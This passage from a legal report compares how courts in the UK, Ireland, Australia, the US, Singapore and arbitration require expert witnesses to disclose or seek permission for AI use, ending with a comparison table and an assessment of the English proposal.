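Disclosure is best suited to this honest but unaware expert, who has to think about their use of AI before signing. It does less about a determined liar, though it makes the lie more specific and therefore riskier. It also doesn't decide which uses are acceptable. The rule committee could do that by turning Waksman's advice into a narrow ban on letting AI answer the question the court has asked the expert, and leaving every other use to the duty to disclose.

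## Rules for experts in other courts and countries

The recommended declaration will cover only some of the courts in which a UK expert may appear, even if the rule committee adopts it. The Civil Justice Council described its remit as "firmly related to civil justice", and the Civil Procedure Rules apply only in England and Wales. The surgeon in the roofer's case might also give evidence in family or criminal courts, which have their own rules.

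### Other courts in the UK

In the family courts of England and Wales, Part 25 of the Family Procedure Rules and Practice Direction 25B govern experts. Neither mentions AI, although the judge in *Cornwall* thought the practice direction could already require experts to disclose some uses. In cases about children, nobody may instruct an expert without the court's permission, which the judge can give only if the evidence is necessary. A judge worried about AI could set conditions when giving permission.

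Part 19 of the Criminal Procedure Rules, which covers experts in criminal cases, doesn't mention AI either, but it requires a report to include whatever the court needs to decide whether the opinion is reliable enough to admit. PD 35 has no equivalent requirement. Under Part 19, if a pathologist's opinion depends on an AI count of damaged cells, the report should explain how the count was made and why the court can trust it.

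A rape trial that a judge halted in 2026 shows that people are using AI in criminal cases before there is any rule on it. According to the Court of Appeal's *R v FGD* (2026), the complainant was the only prosecution witness. A dispute during cross-examination led the judge to order a full download of the complainant's phone. The download contained a summary of their recollections and 24 questions a defence lawyer might ask, with suggested answers. The complainant said they had "put stuff into AI" to prepare for court.

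Criminal courts forbid anyone to coach witnesses, because even an honest witness may adjust an account to fit what seems to be needed. The judge decided that the documents showed coaching, whether by AI or by a person, and that a fair trial was now impossible. In June 2026 the Court of Appeal treated the documents as AI-generated, reversed his decision and ordered a retrial. It accepted that the ban on coaching covers AI, but thought a jury could take the coaching into account. The complainant had apparently given their main account in a recorded police interview years before using AI, so only the answers in cross-examination were in doubt. The use of AI had also left a complete written record, whereas human coaching usually happens in private.

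An expert who saves every prompt gives a court the same kind of record. But if the expert uses a chatbot from the start, there is no earlier account to compare with the report, which is another reason for experts to write down a provisional opinion before using one.

The court wanted all witnesses "firmly discouraged" from using AI to prepare to give evidence. It was dealing with a witness of fact and didn't discuss experts. Under *R v Momodou* (2005), the leading case on coaching, experts may train in the general technique of giving evidence, but not for a particular forthcoming trial. An expert who used a chatbot to rehearse for an upcoming cross-examination would probably break that rule. Using AI to write a report is a separate matter, which the court didn't address.

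The judges noted the CJC's consultation and suggested that the police chiefs' council, the Crown Prosecution Service and the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee might consider how to regulate AI in criminal cases. No AI declaration for criminal experts appears to have followed by early December 2026.

Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own courts and rules, and neither appears to have a rule on experts' use of AI. In *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016), a Scottish case, the Supreme Court largely adopted the *Ikarian Reefer* principles and stressed that an expert must explain the basis of an opinion. A Scottish judge could use that requirement to ask whether an expert relied on a chatbot. Professional guidance in Scotland tells solicitors to check what AI produces, but it isn't addressed to experts.

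### Ireland's compulsory declaration

An expert from Belfast who gives evidence in Dublin faces a much clearer rule. The Courts Service of Ireland's *New Practice Directions on the responsible use of Gen AI* announced that directions for the High Court and the Court of Appeal would apply from 1 September 2026. The law firm Carson McDowell (2026) explains what the High Court's direction, HC 142, requires of experts.

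Every expert must declare at the start of the report that, unless expressly stated otherwise, they have not used generative AI to produce its substantive content, and that the content reflects their own opinions, knowledge and evidence. Experts who used generative AI to prepare the report must also disclose how and how much they used it, so that the court and the parties can assess the report's "reliability, independence and evidential weight".

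The Irish rule is the closest existing rule to the English recommendation. It avoids the ambiguity of an English report with no declaration, because in Ireland a report without one is incomplete, and anyone can see that from its first page.

The Irish declaration is also narrower because it covers generating content but not influencing it. A valuer who let a chatbot suggest which sales to compare, then wrote the report unaided, could sign it truthfully. The separate duty to disclose might still apply, since the valuer used the chatbot in preparing the report. The Journal, an Irish news site, describes that duty as covering any "material" use, which would leave out trivial help. The direction is also limited to generative AI, whereas the English recommendation refers to AI in general. A model that only measures a tear on a scan may therefore fall outside the Irish direction.

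A party that breaches the Irish High Court's practice direction on generative AI may have to pay costs, and the court may reject its documents or strike out its claim or defence. The client bears these penalties, so an Irish solicitor has good reason to ask the expert about AI before serving the report. Irish Legal News' *High Court practice direction imposes verification requirement on use of generative AI* adds that the court can direct anyone who files a document to disclose whether they used generative AI for it.

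### Permission in New South Wales

The strictest rule for experts in this comparison is Australian. Under the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025), known as Practice Note SC Gen 23, an expert may not use generative AI to draft or prepare any part of a report without the court's prior leave, meaning its permission. The application must state:

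- what the expert wants to use the AI for;
- which program and version they would use, and its privacy settings;
- what benefit they expect;
- which documents they would give it.

An expert who gets permission must disclose which parts of the report relied on AI and name the program and version. They must also attach a record of how they used it, including any prompts, unless the court excuses them. They must attach any professional code that deals with their use of AI.

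The practice note's examples of uses for which an expert might get permission include analysing sound or video, searching very large datasets and statistical analysis. Experts were evidently expected to ask for help with data more than with writing.

Getting permission in advance is impractical when a claimant needs an expert report to start the case, because no judge is managing it yet. So in professional negligence claims and some workplace injury claims, the practice note lets the claimant ask at the first directions hearing for permission to rely on a report prepared with AI. By then the expert has done the work, and if the judge refuses, the claimant can't use the report.

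The English working group's definition of administrative use repeats much of this practice note's list of exempt tools, including the condition that the tool "otherwise does not generate substantive content". The February proposal left the status of search engines unclear, but the note exempts those that return a list of websites and not those that write what looks like a personalised answer. That distinction was clear when search engines mostly produced lists. Many now show a list and a written answer on the same page, so an expert in Sydney could start an exempt search and end up reading AI-written text.

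The practice note also permits AI summaries of documents, subject to confidentiality rules. The surgeon could probably have AI summarise the roofer's records to find the right pages, but would be unwise to base part of the report on the summary without the court's permission. Asking a chatbot to criticise a draft is harder to classify, because a paragraph added in response is arguably content that AI helped to prepare. A cautious expert in New South Wales would have to ask the court for permission. English experts will face similar doubts about what "influenced" covers, but a cautious one can resolve them by disclosing the use in the report.

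Other courts in the state have adopted the note. The Local Court of New South Wales' *Generative Artificial Intelligence* applied the note, and any later amendments to it, from 12 January 2026. By Lawyers, a publisher of legal guides, reports that the state also amended its court rules, including the code of conduct for expert witnesses. Experts who haven't read a practice note about AI should therefore still see the restriction in the code.

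### Victoria's preference for disclosure

Neighbouring Victoria considered the permission rule and largely rejected it. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Court user guidelines to support safe use of AI* records that representatives of the state's Supreme Court saw "no appetite" for making experts ask permission. Law Firms Australia, which represents large firms, thought that if experts disclosed their use of AI, the cost and delay of seeking permission would be out of proportion to the risk. The Victorian Bar disagreed and wanted to ban experts from using AI unless they had permission, so that reports would contain experts' own reasoning in their own words.

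Victoria's Supreme Court already requires experts in criminal trials to disclose in their report if they used AI to help generate or express an opinion, under section 7.4 of its practice note on expert evidence. They should also identify any biases that may affect what the AI produced. A separate rule requires them to say whether and how anyone has validated the method behind their opinion.

The commission recommended matching requirements for civil cases, through the code of conduct for expert witnesses. It wanted the guidelines to cover other AI as well as generative AI, partly because experts also use predictive algorithms to form opinions. The guidelines would therefore cover the surgeon's scanning model.

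The commission also saw a problem with the word "expression", which could cover a spell-checker, and warned that the practice note might need refining to prevent too much disclosure. The bias requirement may also be hard to meet. A surgeon could find out and report that a scanning model's makers had tested it mostly on younger patients. But the surgeon could say little about a general chatbot except that its training data may contain biases, and experts would soon copy that sentence from one report to the next.

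Ian Freckelton, an Australian barrister and professor, objected to the commission on more basic grounds. He didn't think it mattered whether an expert wrote a report "with a quill, a proofreader or with AI", provided it was their considered view. He said knowing about the AI would not help a judge much, except that it might prompt questions about whether the view was really the expert's and whether its reasoning was sound. But the English declaration is mostly meant to prompt those questions, since a judge usually can't tell from a well-written report whether anybody considered what it says.

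The commission decided against compulsory disclosure for written legal arguments because it thought disclosure would become a "box ticking" exercise. It finished this work before November 2025, so it drew the same distinction between lawyers and experts several months before the CJC's interim report did. This gives the distinction some independent support, although both bodies relied heavily on the views of judges and lawyers.

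The commission reports that Canada's Federal Court requires expert witnesses to disclose AI use. The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia's *Practice and procedure update* (2026) announced a practice direction on the responsible use of AI by parties, lawyers and private experts.

### American orders about court filings

Some American courts have required people to disclose AI use since well before the Civil Justice Council (CJC) began its work, but their orders mainly cover lawyers' documents. The CJC's interim report quotes two of these orders.

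In the Northern District of Texas, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a brief (a written legal argument) must disclose this on its first page. The judge can then ask which parts they prepared with AI. The rule doesn't cover expert reports because they aren't briefs.

Magistrate Judge José Arteaga's order in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania is wider, applying to any "paper filed with the Court". It requires lawyers and unrepresented parties to disclose the AI-generated passages, the tool and how it was used, and to certify that every citation is accurate. It would probably not cover an expert who privately used ChatGPT to write a report. Under federal procedure, parties also normally send expert reports to each other and file them only when they use them in the case. The order might apply if a lawyer used AI to write the expert's report and then filed it, much as the lawyer in *LeDoux*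 seems to have done.

Some American courts do not want such orders. The Illinois Supreme Court's policy is that disclosure of AI use should not be required in pleadings. According to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause*, Judge Leonie Brinkema said in June 2026 that the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, did not plan to issue any AI-specific orders, although lawyers who cite nonexistent cases there should expect sanctions.

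Experts in the United States are therefore more likely to have to disclose AI use under the general rules on expert reports, which require them to state the basis for their opinions and the facts or data behind them. A judge applying those rules treated one expert team's prompts as material the team should have disclosed.

### Singapore and arbitration

Singapore's courts let people use generative AI to prepare court documents without having to say so unless the court asks. If it does, they must be ready to identify the AI-generated parts and explain how they checked them. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission, the Singapore guide also warns that asking one AI tool to confirm another's output isn't enough, which is sound advice for an expert checking references.

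The guide is written for court users generally and appears to have no separate rules for experts. Its approach resembles the one English judges take to lawyers. This approach suits experts less well, because a judge who sees no sign that an expert used AI has no reason to ask about it.

In arbitration, the parties pay a private tribunal to decide their dispute, and can agree many of the rules themselves. Engineers, accountants and valuers often give evidence in arbitrations. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body based in London, has a guideline on AI that it last updated in September 2025, according to the Civil Justice Council. The guideline includes model wording for an agreement between the parties or an order by the tribunal. It doesn't bind an expert by itself, so an expert should ask the instructing lawyers at the start whether any agreement or order deals with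 AI.

### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

The best-known American proposal on AI evidence deals with reliability. Under the existing Rule 702, a party that calls an expert in a federal court must show that the expert's evidence more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. If the surgeon relied on a scanning model, the judge could examine the model under that test. Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply if nobody calls an expert and a technician who knows nothing about the model presents its answer.

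The version of Rule 707 released for public comment in August 2025 would extend Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Many commenters thought that term was too broad. Some wanted to always require an expert, while others thought good validation tests could be enough.

The committee, which Furman chairs, redrafted the rule in May 2026 to cover "artificial intelligence" instead. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. The accompanying note suggests that judges consider whether the training data suits the people in the case, whether anyone independent has evaluated the system and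 whether its output can be reproduced. If nobody can explain how the system reached its answer, the judge should usually exclude the evidence, unless an expert can show through validation studies or similar proof that the system's error rate is low.

The committee then decided not to publish the new draft for comment. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* put the rule's earliest effective date more than three years away. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

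Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, also worries less about experts than about other witnesses, such as a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit. He argues, in a passage reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), that American rules already require experts to show that their AI tools are reliable.

Even if the United States adopted Rule 707, the rule would not replace the English declaration. It would not apply to an expert who gives evidence in person, and it depends on everyone knowing that the evidence came from AI. A surgeon who let a chatbot decide what caused the tear and never mentioned it would present the opinion as their own, and the judge would examine the surgeon's stated reasoning. But if the surgeon declared using a scanning model that nobody had ever tested, the declaration would not keep the model's measurement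 out of evidence.

### The rules side by side

| Place | Instrument | Covers experts? | What triggers it | What someone must say or seek | Consequence of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, civil | CJC recommendation, not in force | Yes | AI generated or influenced substantive content | A declaration detailed enough to test the evidence | Not settled |
| Ireland | Practice Direction HC 142 | Yes | Every report, with more detail if the expert used generative AI | A standard declaration, and the nature and extent of any use | Costs, rejected documents or a claim or defence struck out |
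| New South Wales | Practice Note SC Gen 23 | Yes | Using generative AI to draft or prepare any part of a report | The court's permission, then disclosure and a record of use | No fixed penalty in the note |
| Victoria, criminal trials | Practice note on expert evidence, section 7.4 | Yes | AI helped to generate or express the opinion | Disclosure of the use and possible biases | The court may take it into account |
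| Northern District of Texas | Local civil rule | No | Generative AI helped to prepare a brief | A notice on the first page | Left to the judge |
| Eastern District of Pennsylvania | Judge Arteaga's order | Probably not | A lawyer or unrepresented party used generative AI for a filing | The passages, tool and use, with checked citations | Referral to the state bar, fines or other sanctions |
| Singapore | Courts' guide on generative AI | No separate rule | The court asks | Which parts AI generated and how the user checked them | Left to the court |
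| Arbitration | Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' guideline | If the parties or tribunal apply it to them | Set by the agreement or order | Set by the agreement or order | Left to the tribunal |
| US federal courts | Proposed Rule 707, not adopted | No | A party offers AI output without an expert | Proof of reliability, and notice | The judge excludes the evidence |

### How the English choice compares

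In February 2026 the CJC's working group found no international consensus on AI declarations and decided that a full review would not be the best use of its limited resources. That was reasonable for lawyers' documents, on which courts still disagree. But the rules for experts are more alike, and England would be following other courts if it required disclosure. Ireland, Victoria's criminal courts and, by the commission's account, Canada's Federal Court all require it, and New South Wales does once a judge has given permission to use AI.

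The English wording is among the broadest because of the word "influenced". Victoria's rule probably also covers a chatbot that only changed the surgeon's mind, because the chatbot helped to generate the opinion, but the Irish declaration does not clearly cover that use. If the committee finds "influenced" too vague, it could follow Ireland and use a simple declaration about generated content, with a separate duty to disclose any other use that matters to the evidence.

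English civil trials rarely have juries, which also makes it easier to rely on disclosure, because a judge can admit the scan measurement and discount it later. This works only if the other side's expert can find out how well the model performs. Victoria's requirement to explain how the method has been validated would help, and it would add a sentence or two to an English declaration.

It is too early to tell how well experts comply with any of these rules. The Irish direction had been in force for only three months by early December 2026. An expert who works in both Dublin and London could reasonably put the Irish declaration at the start of every report now, and also state any way AI influenced the opinion.
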